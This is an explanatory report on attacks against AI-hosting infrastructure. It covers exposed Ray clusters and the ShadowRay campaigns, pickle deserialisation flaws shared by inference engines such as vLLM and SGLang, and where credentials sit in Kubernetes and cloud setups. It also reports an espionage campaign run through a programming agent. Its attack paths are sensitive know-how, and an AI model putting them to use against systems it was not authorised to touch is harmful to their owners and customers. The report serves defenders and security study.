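# Remote code execution and credential theft in attacks on AI-hosting infrastructure

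## What the two stages are and how AI hosting is built

AI-hosting infrastructure is the computer systems that store machine-learning models, train them, run them and carry users' requests to them. It includes public sites where people download models, clusters of machines with graphics processors, and servers that answer typed questions. Attackers who break into these systems usually get a server to run their commands and steal the passwords, tokens and keys it can access. Intruders have long done both in attacks on mail servers and office networks. AI hosting differs mainly in how many of its programs take files and text from strangers, and in what those programs can access, including costly hardware and model services that bill by use.

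Remote code execution (RCE) means running commands on someone else's computer over a network without authorization. The commands run with the permissions of the program the attacker compromised. If that program can read only one folder and reach one database, the attacker can do only the same, unless they exploit another weakness to gain more access.

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a token or an API key, which is a string that a program sends with its requests to identify its owner. Signing keys, the secrets a system uses to issue tokens, are also credentials. Credential exfiltration means copying credentials from the system that holds them to a place the attacker controls. The original credential still works, so its owner may not notice the theft. The copy works until the credential expires or someone rotates it, which means replacing it and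 making the old one invalid.

### The order of an intrusion

Most defenders describe intrusions using terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It sorts attackers' actions by purpose into fifteen "tactics", from reconnaissance to impact. Six of them cover the usual steps of a break-in. Initial access is getting into the network, and execution is running malicious code there. Credential access is stealing account names and passwords. Lateral movement is going from the first compromised system to others, often with those stolen credentials. Exfiltration is stealing data, and impact is manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

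The two stages do not match ATT&CK's tactics one to one. ATT&CK's execution tactic is broader than RCE. Its definition, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, covers "adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system", and so includes a program that an intruder starts after an ordinary login. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an internet-facing server often achieves initial access and execution in a single step. Credential exfiltration spans two tactics, credential access and exfiltration, because finding a key and moving it out of the victim's systems are separate acts, and a defender who misses the first may still stop the second.

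An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 closely followed the usual order. The attackers worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), a catalogue entry that MITRE has continued to update, they got in through server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means tricking a server into sending a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) records that they then took authentication certificates from configuration files. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) reports that they used harvested credentials to log in to internal APIs, databases, logging systems and container registries, which store programs packaged with the software they need.

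Many intrusions skip or repeat steps. An attacker can log in with a stolen credential to gain initial access, raise their privileges or keep their access, and MITRE lists the technique under each of these purposes.

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK and presents it as a complement to the older catalogue. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2020) has sixteen tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI model access and AI attack staging, concern attacks on a model itself, such as poisoning it. The fourteen shared tactics are the relevant ones for defending a server that holds many keys, which suggests that break-ins at AI hosts are mostly conventional.

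The lateral movement tactic in ATLAS, which MITRE added only in October 2025, lists model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks and training pipelines as places an intruder may move to next. It also includes AI agents, because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. MITRE grades each technique by how far it has been put into practice. Searching a compromised system for badly stored credentials and getting a victim to load an unsafe model file both have the top grade, "realized". Overwriting an image in a victim's container registry is one grade lower, "demonstrated".

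Both catalogues, ATLAS and ATT&CK, are changing quickly, so older incident reports may use labels that no longer match. MITRE (2026) reported in May that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. For ATT&CK, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split the defence evasion tactic into stealth and defence impairment, a change ATLAS had not adopted by July. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October added techniques that target or use AI.

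### How each stage feeds the other

Hostile code that runs as a server's program can read whatever that program can read. A program that calls a paid model service needs a usable key when it makes the call, so encrypting the key on disk gives little protection against such code. According to MITRE, an attacker who compromises an application on a cloud machine or in a container may also be able to reach the interfaces that manage the cloud account or the containers, or the underlying machine.

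A stolen credential can also lead to code execution. This is easiest to see in Kubernetes, the open-source system many companies use to run programs across a cluster, a group of machines managed together. Each machine is called a node. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are small groups of one or more containers, and divides the cluster into namespaces. Anyone with permission to create a workload in a namespace can start a program there. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, that permission also implicitly grants access to the namespace's stored secrets and to the rights of every service account in it. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. An attacker who steals a token with this permission can therefore run code without exploiting a software flaw. According to the same guide, a permission that appears to allow only reading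 from a node's management interface also allows its holder to run commands in every pod on that node. For these reasons, the guide advises operators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak.

In a July 2025 campaign, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, to bypass the login and run code. MITRE records that they then read the server's configuration files and extracted the keys it uses to validate certain data. With those keys, they could forge data that the server would accept as its own, and so run code on it again later. Fixing the original flaws would not by itself have kept them out, because the keys would still have worked.

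Either stage can also occur alone. Some intruders want only the processors, which they can use to mine cryptocurrency without stealing any credentials. Credentials can also leak from a system that never ran an attacker's code. Kubernetes' *Secrets* gives the example of a web server with complicated logic and an unnoticed flaw that lets outsiders read its files, including a private key. SSRF can have a similar result when a cloud machine responds with its own credentials. Staff also sometimes publish keys by mistake, for example in source code. A thief who logs in with a valid key may use no malware, which MITRE notes makes the intrusion harder to detect.

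### The parts of AI hosting

A model passes through several systems between its publication and its first answer to a customer. Large companies run all of these systems themselves, while small ones rent some from others.

Many models come from a model and dataset hub, a site where people publish and download models and training data. Hugging Face runs the best-known public one. Anyone with an account can upload files to a hub, along with descriptions and settings. MITRE notes that loading a model often requires executing saved code, and that a model package may include templates, configuration and processing steps that influence what the software does. The hub also holds its users' access tokens, credentials for the storage behind the site, and the keys its internal services use to authenticate to one another.

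Hubs and most training operations use data-processing workers to convert, check and preview datasets. Each worker is one running process or container. Workers accept whatever a user uploads or links to, in dozens of formats, some of which allow a script to accompany the data. They commonly hold credentials for large stores of data, because they need to read and write to them, and a service-account token for the cluster they run in.

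The training cluster is a group of nodes with graphics processors that adjusts a model to new data. It takes in datasets, existing models and software libraries. Its normal function is to run other people's programs, called jobs, so its security depends on who may submit them. Training jobs usually carry cloud credentials for storage, a hub token for fetching and publishing models, and a key for the experiment tracker. The nodes may also hold login keys for one another.

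An experiment tracker, such as the widely used MLflow, records the settings, results and model files of each training run so that researchers can compare runs. Trackers accept nearly anything that a training job or a user's browser sends, including names, measurements, files and file locations. They also hold a database password and, usually, credentials for the storage that contains the finished models.

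The inference engine is the software that loads a model and answers requests with it, such as vLLM or SGLang. Besides prompts, it accepts model files, images or links to images, and, when a model is too large for one machine, messages from its own processes on other machines. An engine needs few credentials, often only a hub token, but it usually has access to more because the node it runs on has its own cloud identity.

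Companies that use models from several providers often run an AI gateway, a server that holds the providers' keys and passes requests from applications to the providers. Each key identifies a customer to a provider, which bills that customer for any use of the key. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway. It receives requests from every application that depends on it and settings from its administrators. No other part of AI hosting holds so many credentials with direct cash value in such a small program. Besides the provider keys, LiteLLM holds the keys it has issued to its own users, an administrator's master key, and the password to the database that stores much of this information.

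All of these systems are built from other people's software, which arrives through a package registry. PyPI, the public registry for Python, lets any registered author publish a library. It stores authors' accounts and publishing tokens, and companies that publish there also keep publishing tokens in their automated build systems. Anyone who has a publishing token can put code on the machines of everyone who installs the next release. Container registries work in much the same way for whole program images. MITRE warns that if an attacker overwrites an image, people and automated pipelines that pull it by name will receive the attacker's version.

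### Where credentials lie and what they open

Credentials are stored in a fairly small number of conventional places, which helps both administrators and thieves. TeamPCP, a criminal group active in 2026, built a program that checks more than 50 file locations for credentials from cloud, container and software build systems, according to MITRE.

| Place | What commonly lies there | What it opens |
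|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that a program receives at its start) | Provider keys, hub tokens, database passwords | Paid model use at the owner's cost, private models, the database |
| Configuration files and source code | Cloud keys, login keys for other machines, registry logins | Cloud accounts, further servers, packages and images that others install |
| Databases | Keys of a service's users, provider keys stored by a gateway | Many customers' accounts at once |
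| Instance metadata service (an address inside a cloud machine) | Temporary cloud credentials | Whatever the machine's role permits, often file storage |
| Service-account token inside a pod | The cluster identity of that pod | The cluster's management interface, within the account's permissions |
| Logs | Keys that someone passed in a request or a start-up command | Whatever the logged key opens |

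Kubernetes stores confidential data in an object called a Secret, which a pod receives as a file or an environment variable. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the cluster's data store keeps Secrets unencrypted unless an operator turns encryption on, and anyone allowed to create a pod in a namespace can read every Secret there.

A program must sign its requests to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with credentials, and *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* explains how hard it is to distribute long-lived keys safely to machines that are created and removed automatically. AWS therefore lets an owner attach a role to a machine, and programs on that machine fetch temporary credentials with the role's permissions from the metadata service. AWS rotates these credentials automatically, according to *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Rotation limits how long a stolen copy works, but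 it does little against an intruder who can still fetch the next one. A thief's access depends on the role's permissions. Developers sometimes grant a new role more than it requires, according to AWS, and an owner can attach the same role to many machines.

Every Kubernetes pod receives a service account token by default, but the default account has almost no permissions, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. The danger comes from permissions that operators add later. Before version 1.22, these tokens were long-lived and static; newer versions issue short-lived ones tied to the pod. If an operator deletes a compromised pod, the cluster invalidates its token at once. However, an outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept it until it expires, a gap noted for developers in the Kubernetes documentation.

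Provider keys, hub tokens and publishing tokens often don't expire and stay valid until someone revokes them. An ordinary stolen token lets a thief act as one user, but a stolen signing key is worse because it lets the thief make valid tokens for other users. For SAML, a common standard for single sign-on, MITRE notes that someone with the signing certificate can forge tokens with any permissions and any lifetime. Some companies move their credentials into a cloud secret store, a service that hands them out on request. This takes the credentials off the disk, but an attacker who controls a program with access to the store can still request them. MITRE lists such stores among the places where intruders look for credentials.

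### From outside data to running code

Most unwanted code execution in these systems has one of five causes. The first is missing authentication, where a service designed to run jobs or commands accepts them from anyone who can reach it. The second is unsafe deserialisation, where a program turns received data back into program objects in a way that lets the data run code. In template injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a program treats as a template and executes. In command injection, a program inserts outside text, such as a file name, into a command, and the operating system runs part of that text as a separate command. The fifth cause is a poisoned dependency, a software library to which an attacker has added malicious code that runs with the permissions of any program that installs it.

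Suppose a company of a dozen people, called Larkfield, hosts custom models on rented cloud machines. In one request, a law firm asks Larkfield to take a specific public model, train it further on the documents at a link the firm provides, and answer a test question using the retrained model.

The request first reaches Larkfield's gateway, which looks up the law firm's key in a database. The firm has included a template for its prompts, and if the gateway executes templates without restriction, outside text could run as code there. An administrative function without a login check would give attackers a second way in. An attacker who got in could reach the keys for three outside model providers, the database password and, through the database, every other Larkfield customer's key. With a careless log setting, the gateway would also have written the law firm's key to a file that support staff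 can read.

Next a worker fetches the documents. The link might point to an address inside Larkfield's network, and the worker could then return cloud credentials without running any of the attacker's code. The archive behind the link could contain serialised objects that run code when the worker opens them, or a file name that ends up in a conversion command. The worker's role can read and write all customers' data, because Larkfield found it simplest to give every machine the same role. The pod also contains a service-account token.

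The training cluster then downloads the public model from a hub and several libraries from a package registry. Neither comes from the law firm, so even an honest customer can set off an attack, through a model file that executes code when loaded or a poisoned release of a library. The training job carries a hub token that can publish under Larkfield's name. It reports its results to the experiment tracker, which requires no password on the internal network and has its own storage credentials.

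Finally, the inference engine loads the new model, applies the chat template that came with it, and answers the test question. The model file and the template are two more places where data can run as code, and that code could reach the engine's hub token and service-account token.

Larkfield's worst exposure comes from the way these parts are combined. The worker that opens the documents never handles a provider key. But Larkfield runs everything in one namespace, and the worker's service account can create workloads because it also starts the training jobs. Hostile code in the worker could use the account's token to start a new pod, give it access to the gateway's Secrets and read the provider keys. If the gateway had its own namespace, the token would still give access to the customers' documents and the training jobs, but not to the provider keys.

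## Ray clusters left open to the internet, 2023 to 2026

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Companies use it to train, adjust and run models. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025), engineers can move the same work from a single machine to thousands of nodes without managing the complexity of a distributed system. Anyscale maintains Ray and sells a hosted version.

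Users submit work to a Ray cluster as jobs, which can be Python programs or ordinary system commands. They often do this through the dashboard, a web page with a programming interface behind it. Ray starts each job and distributes its parts across the nodes. Before November 2025, Ray could not check who had sent a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run code on the cluster without needing a malicious model file or a programming error to exploit.

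### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Each received a CVE, the public identifier of a known software flaw. Anyscale soon fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of authentication, which Bishop Fox (2023) rated critical. Bishop Fox first published that number for a different flaw, a server-side request forgery (SSRF) in the dashboard, and corrected the mistake on 4 December, so older reports can mix up the two. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* reverses them. It also quotes Bishop Fox's warning that an attacker could retrieve highly privileged cloud credentials from a Ray installation on AWS.

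In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale held that the missing authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company argued that Ray's purpose is to run submitted code, so anyone who can send requests to the dashboard can run code there by design. On this view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure their clusters properly. It still promised the feature for a future release, as an extra layer of security.

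Anyscale was right that no ordinary patch could help, since Ray would be useless if it refused to run submitted code. Ray's documentation also stated the condition for safe use. But Anyscale's argument depends on operators trusting everyone who can reach their dashboards, and many had not limited access to people they trusted. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, reported that many ready-made deployment templates set the dashboard to listen on every network interface of the machine. According to Oligo, Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting, and industry experts whom the firm consulted had not known that the dashboard accepted jobs.

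Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, another security company, suggested in remarks published by eSecurity Planet that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the immediate subnet by default. This would have addressed Anyscale's worry about false confidence, because it enforces the boundary that the documentation asks operators to build. The worry was a weak reason for having no login at all, because a login keeps out strangers who have no token even if some operators rely on it too heavily.

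The dispute also made exposed clusters harder to find. When a software maker contests a report, the CVE Program can mark the entry "disputed" without deciding who is right. Many scanners ignore disputed entries, according to Oligo. OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain the entry when Oligo checked. GitHub's advisory dates from November 2023, and GitHub reviewed it 22 months later, on 30 September 2025, according to OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023).

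Even a scanner that reads the entry can give misleading results. In October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) was still marked as disputed and rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although every release before 2.52.0 lacked authentication. A tool that compares version numbers with that list would not flag an open cluster running 2.9.0. It would also give the same warning for a well-isolated 2.8.0 cluster as for one that anyone could reach.

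### The first campaign

Oligo sells software that monitors programs as they run, and its report ends with advice to buy that kind of protection. The report's evidence came largely from the open clusters. The researchers could read the attackers' commands in the job history on Ray's dashboard. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or connections that gave an intruder continuing control. The researchers traced one miner to a shared mining pool, where the attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 participants.

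MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, named after Oligo's term for the flaw, uses Oligo's dates for the campaign, September 2023 to March 2024. The first miner Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The September date is based on an internet address that had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, which is weak evidence of a break-in. Oligo wrote only that the breach might have started before the flaw became public.

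The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo's headline refers to thousands of compromised servers and its text to hundreds of compromised clusters. Press coverage such as The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* repeated Oligo's findings without a separate count. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, independently reported 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. One dashboard can control many nodes, so hundreds of clusters and thousands of machines could both be correct, but Censys' count gives little support to a figure of thousands of separately exposed dashboards. Some of the 315 may not have been open to attack, because Censys found a login page on 77% of them. Ray had no login at the time, so some operators may have put one in front of it.

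Oligo also estimated, based on rental prices, that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost a billion dollars. Those prices reached $858,480 a year for one machine on AWS. At that rate, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would cost a billion dollars. The estimate does not measure what victims lost or what attackers earned.

Oligo found many kinds of credentials on the compromised clusters, some of them in environment variables or in the history of earlier commands.

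| Credential within reach | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Production database passwords | Copy whole databases and, on some machines, alter or encrypt them |
| Private SSH keys (login keys for other machines) | Enter more machines built from the same template |
| Cloud and Kubernetes access | Take over further workloads and read the cluster's secrets |
| OpenAI tokens | Use up the victim's paid credit |
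| Hugging Face tokens | Read private repositories and replace published models |
| Stripe tokens | Drain payment accounts |
| Slack tokens | Read company messages and post new ones |

The evidence of theft is much narrower. The job histories showed attackers reading files of password hashes, scrambled passwords that an attacker can sometimes unscramble, but for the other credentials Oligo described only what an attacker could have done. Anyone who controlled those machines could have copied the credentials, so the owners had good reason to change them all, but Oligo did not show that anyone had emptied a payment account or replaced a model. Oligo reported the OpenAI tokens to OpenAI and notified many of the affected companies.

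Anyscale responded with a free tool that checks whether an outside server can connect to a cluster's ports. Anyscale explained that the tool can miss an exposure if a firewall forwards traffic from a different port, and that a warning does not prove that Ray is listening on the open port or that it accepts unauthenticated traffic.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Attackers were still taking over Ray clusters this way in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo described a new campaign by different attackers, the most prominent of whom used the name IronErn440. The researchers identified the campaign in early November and thought it could have been running since September 2024.

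The attackers kept their malware on GitLab, and infected machines fetched a fresh copy every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened another account there within two hours. Removing the accounts interrupted the supply of malware but did not secure the open dashboards.

Inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to start their malware on every working node, so they could spread between nodes without another flaw or a stolen password. Infected machines also sent test jobs to other clusters' dashboards over the internet, and the attackers installed the full malware wherever a test succeeded. Lumelsky and Elbaz compared this to a worm. They also inferred from the style of the code and its comments that a language model had written parts of the malware.

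The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency on the victims' processors, preferably expensive graphics processors. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Several groups competed for the same machines, and their programs shut down one another's miners and sometimes the owners' work. The attackers also installed a tool for overloading websites with traffic.

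Lumelsky and Elbaz reported credential theft more directly than Oligo had in 2024. They wrote that the attackers took MySQL credentials from job settings and configuration files, and that these gave full administrative access to a production database. They also found security tokens and cloud credentials on compromised machines, and a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets on one server. As in the first campaign, the attackers could reach all of this, but the report does not establish that they copied all of it.

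The campaign's best-known number, 230,000, is the number of Ray servers visible on the internet according to Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, not the number of victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledged that some were honeypots, decoys researchers set up to attract attackers, and that they had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. They also described the growth inconsistently, as a rise from a few thousand servers in one place and a tenfold increase in another, though a rise from a few thousand to 230,000 would be far more than tenfold. The figure is not directly comparable with the 315 hosts that Censys had found, because the two counts came from different companies using different methods. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* repeated the 230,000 from Oligo and so does not confirm it.

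### An attack through the developer's browser

CVE-2025-62593 allowed a web page open in a developer's browser to send jobs to Ray running on the developer's laptop. This made Ray unsafe even when it accepted connections only from that laptop, a setup that appears to follow Anyscale's advice.

Ray tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any whose User-Agent header, the label software uses to identify itself, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels normally do. According to the Ray project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), this check failed because Firefox and Safari let a page's code change the label. Browsers also normally prevent one site from interacting freely with another, but attackers could get around that with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and a program on the victim's machine as the same site. If a developer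 merely visited a malicious page or loaded a malicious advertisement, the attacker could run commands on the developer's laptop. Chrome did not let pages change the label, so this attack did not work there.

The advisory warned that attackers could use an employee's browser in the same way to reach Ray inside a private company network. This is a more serious problem for Anyscale's 2023 position than either mining campaign. The victims of those campaigns had left their dashboards open to the internet, against the documentation. But because browsers run code from outside websites, an employee's browser could pass an attacker's job to a cluster that was closed to the internet.

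Avi Lumelsky of Oligo first suggested that the label check could fail. Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, worked out the full attack and reported it. On 26 November 2025, the Ray project published the advisory and released version 2.52.0, which fixed the flaw by replacing the label check with proper controls on where a browser request comes from.

On 17 August 2026 CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. Federal agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines CISA sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Anyscale accepted the listing as accurate. Writing for the company, Saglam (2026) stressed in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that the reported attacks were on old versions and that every release since 2.52.0 contained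 the fix. Saglam named no victims and gave no number of attacks. The listing confirms that attackers used the flaw, but not how many developers they reached or what credentials they took.

### Tokens and new defaults

Version 2.52.0 also added the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier, on 30 November 2023. That promise came about four months before Oligo published its discovery of the first campaign, although SecurityWeek attributed Anyscale's change of mind to the discovery. When authentication is on, every node and every user's program must present the same secret token. A malicious web page cannot read or guess the token, so authentication would also have stopped the browser attack.

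At first, operators had to turn on token authentication themselves, which reopened the old dispute. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, issued a new one for the default setting and scored the problem 9.3 out of 10 in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that the number was rejected on 2 December 2025, less than a week after it was issued, following a request from MITRE. The reasons were that the report did not identify a valid flaw under "the vendor's product security model" and that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The first reason leaves the vendor to define its product's security boundary and does not address whether the default was safe for users. In February 2026 the matching GitHub advisory, as copied in OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888*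 (2025), still rated the default setting as critical.

Anyscale has since moved towards its critics' view of defaults. According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for local clusters. When a Python script starts its own cluster, Ray creates a token automatically. If an operator starts one from the command line and no token exists, Ray only logs a warning and runs without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, including multi-machine ones. According to that version's documentation, the main node fails to start without a token unless the operator has deliberately turned authentication off.

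These changes help only operators who upgrade, and the token needs protection. It never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted in a file and sends it unencrypted unless the operator sets up an encrypted connection. Everyone who uses the cluster shares one token, so it cannot give users different permissions. An intruder who copies it from a laptop can submit jobs to any cluster that uses it and that the intruder can connect to. Saglam therefore recommended keeping the network closed as well.

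### Counts of other open AI servers

Ray is one of several AI programs that people leave open to the internet. The most widely reported count is for Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own machine. In early 2026 *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelOne and Censys, reported 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. That total includes every host seen over 293 days, in 7.23 million observations. A persistent core of 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. A less established source, longform.social, compared Shodan and Censys data and arrived at 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama hosts. The length of the *Silent Brothers* scan could explain much of the difference, because a long scan adds up machines that appear only briefly and may count a machine more than once if its address changes.

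The risk of being open also differs by program. An open Ray dashboard without authentication runs any command it receives, while an open Ollama server lets strangers use its models at the owner's expense, which is a smaller loss. SentinelOne found that nearly half of the Ollama hosts had tool calling, which lets a model call other software to run code or contact a service. The danger on those hosts depends on what software the owner has connected and whether it acts on a stranger's request, and a count of hosts doesn't measure either.

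Such scans do not show how many companies own the servers, which credentials are stored on them, or whether anyone has broken in. They can also miss vulnerable servers that have a login page, since some AI gateways accept an example password that their owners never changed.

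## Unsafe code shared by several inference engines

Ray runs submitted commands by design, but inference engines are not meant to let strangers run code. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found that several of the best-known engines would run code for anyone who could send a message to one of their internal network ports. Most of these flaws came from the common Python practice of passing messages in a format called pickle, and some projects had copied the faulty code from others.

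### Why engines use pickle

The largest models do not fit on one graphics processor. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes SGLang loading Ling-2.6-1T onto eight, with about 120 gigabytes on each. For such models, an engine usually runs one process per graphics processor, and each process computes part of every answer. Other processes receive users' requests, turn text into the number codes the model uses, and decide which requests to handle next. Processes on one machine can exchange messages over channels that outsiders cannot reach, but an engine spread over several machines has to open network ports.

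The messages contain Python objects, such as batches of requests, settings and tensors (the arrays of numbers that a model computes with). The sender converts each object into bytes, and the receiver converts the bytes back into an object, a step called deserialisation. JSON, a common data format, can represent only text, numbers, lists and a few other simple types, so programmers who use it must write conversions for everything else. Pickle, which comes with Python, handles almost any object without needing a description of its structure. Orca Security attributes pickle's popularity in fast-moving machine-learning projects to this convenience.

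Loading a pickled message can run an attacker's code because the message contains instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's data. The instructions name functions and the values to pass to them, and Python calls those functions as it loads the message. Normally they construct the object, but pickle does not restrict which functions a message may name, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands. Those commands run before the receiving program has an object to inspect. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, therefore advises projects to avoid pickle and use formats built around data, such as JSON or msgpack, a compact binary format.

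Pickle does little harm when the data comes only from trusted processes. The developers expected only an engine's own processes to use its internal ports, but several engines neither checked who had sent a message nor blocked outside connections.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, Oligo, the firm that reported both campaigns against Ray, found the problem in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, Llama Stack received messages through a messaging library called ZeroMQ, using a function that accepts data from the network and unpickles it, on a port that required no authentication. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

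Oligo's researchers then found the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. They published the findings together in November 2025 and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". SGLang's developers (2026) also acknowledge on their project page that they reused code from vLLM, LightLLM and four other projects. According to Oligo, Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its server. Oligo does not document a similar link between Meta's code and vLLM's or NVIDIA's. Meta's Llama Stack may just be where Oligo first noticed the pattern, although The Hacker News described its flaw as the root cause. Other developers could have chosen the same ZeroMQ function independently, because it was easy to use and,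 as Oligo pointed out, documentation rarely warned of the danger.

Copying also makes flaws harder to repair. When vLLM's developers fix a file, the copies in other projects do not change, and a company that searches its software for the CVE number of vLLM's flaw will not find the same code in SGLang. LightLLM, another of SGLang's acknowledged sources, received its own CVE for a critical deserialisation flaw in September 2026 (OffSeq, *CVE-2026-90919*, 2026).

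The projects fixed their engines in different ways. Modular switched to msgpack in June 2025 (CVE-2025-60455), which, like Meta's change, removed pickle from the exchange. NVIDIA's fix (CVE-2025-23254), disclosed in May 2025, added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key can reject messages from anyone who lacks it. The key must also be protected, because an intruder who copied it from one node could send malicious messages to the others. vLLM dealt with CVE-2025-30165, also in May 2025, by making a newer version of its engine the default, which would not have helped users who chose to stay on the old one.

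When Oligo published its report, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis but had made only incomplete fixes. Oligo described both as known problems without CVE numbers, so scanners that look for registered flaws would miss them.

Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but named no victims. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the number of open ports is not a count of vulnerable engines.

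### SGLang's flaws in 2026

SGLang gained another instance of the same flaw in the month that Oligo published. Orca traced the code to a change made on 5 November 2025, which first appeared in version 0.5.5. The code was in the image and video generation component, which starts a broker process to pass jobs to the rest of the engine. The broker unpickled every message it received and listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. According to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, it listened on all interfaces regardless of the address the operator had set, so the port was open even if the operator had limited SGLang to local connections.

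Igor Stepansky of Orca found this flaw, CVE-2026-3059, and also found a similar one, CVE-2026-3060, in a component that lets SGLang process inputs such as images separately from the rest of its work. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. They affect only installations where an operator has turned these components on, so a default installation that handles only text is not exposed.

Stepansky reported the flaws to SGLang and CERT/CC on 4 February 2026. SGLang's maintainers did not reply to CERT/CC, and the details became public on 11 and 12 March, when there was no official fix. Antiproof had found CVE-2026-3059 independently and reported it on 10 March. Because two teams reported the same flaw within five weeks of each other, attackers could probably have found it too, although Orca knew of no attacks at the time.

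SGLang's developers began discussing a fix a week later. In *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, contributor zwang86 (2026) proposed a filter that would stop pickle from calling known dangerous functions. When a maintainer asked about performance, zwang86 measured a delay of 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. The same maintainer thought the flaws were less severe than their CVE entries suggested, since inference services typically run inside private networks. Anyscale made the same argument about Ray, but it is weaker here because SGLang's broker opened its port to every network without the operator's knowledge.

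Another maintainer objected that attackers could bypass the filter however strict its lists were, and zwang86 agreed. The two then compared msgpack with signed messages like NVIDIA's. Msgpack would remove the underlying danger, but it does not support tensors, so each component would need separate work. Signing would leave the existing messages unchanged, but SGLang would have to create keys and distribute them to every process.

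SGLang's next release, version 0.5.10, came out on 5 April, 60 days after Stepansky's report. According to the release notes, it fixed the two network flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, by making the ports accept connections only from the same machine. This stops remote attackers, as Orca had said of the same measure in a patch that CERT/CC drafted. It does not remove pickle, and Orca had counted more than 20 places where SGLang's code loaded pickled data. The release added the filter only to a debugging script with a lesser flaw, CVE-2026-3989.

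Researchers later found flaws in other parts of the engine. The table lists the main ones that let an attacker run code, along with the fixes recorded in the notices and release lists.

| Flaw | Made public in 2026 | How the attacker's code arrives | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | March | Message to an internal port | Version 0.5.10, 5 April |
| CVE-2026-5760 | 20 April | Chat template in a model file | Version 0.5.11, 5 May |
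| CVE-2026-7301 | 18 May | Message to an internal port | None at publication |
| CVE-2026-14890 | 16 July | Message to an internal port | None at publication |
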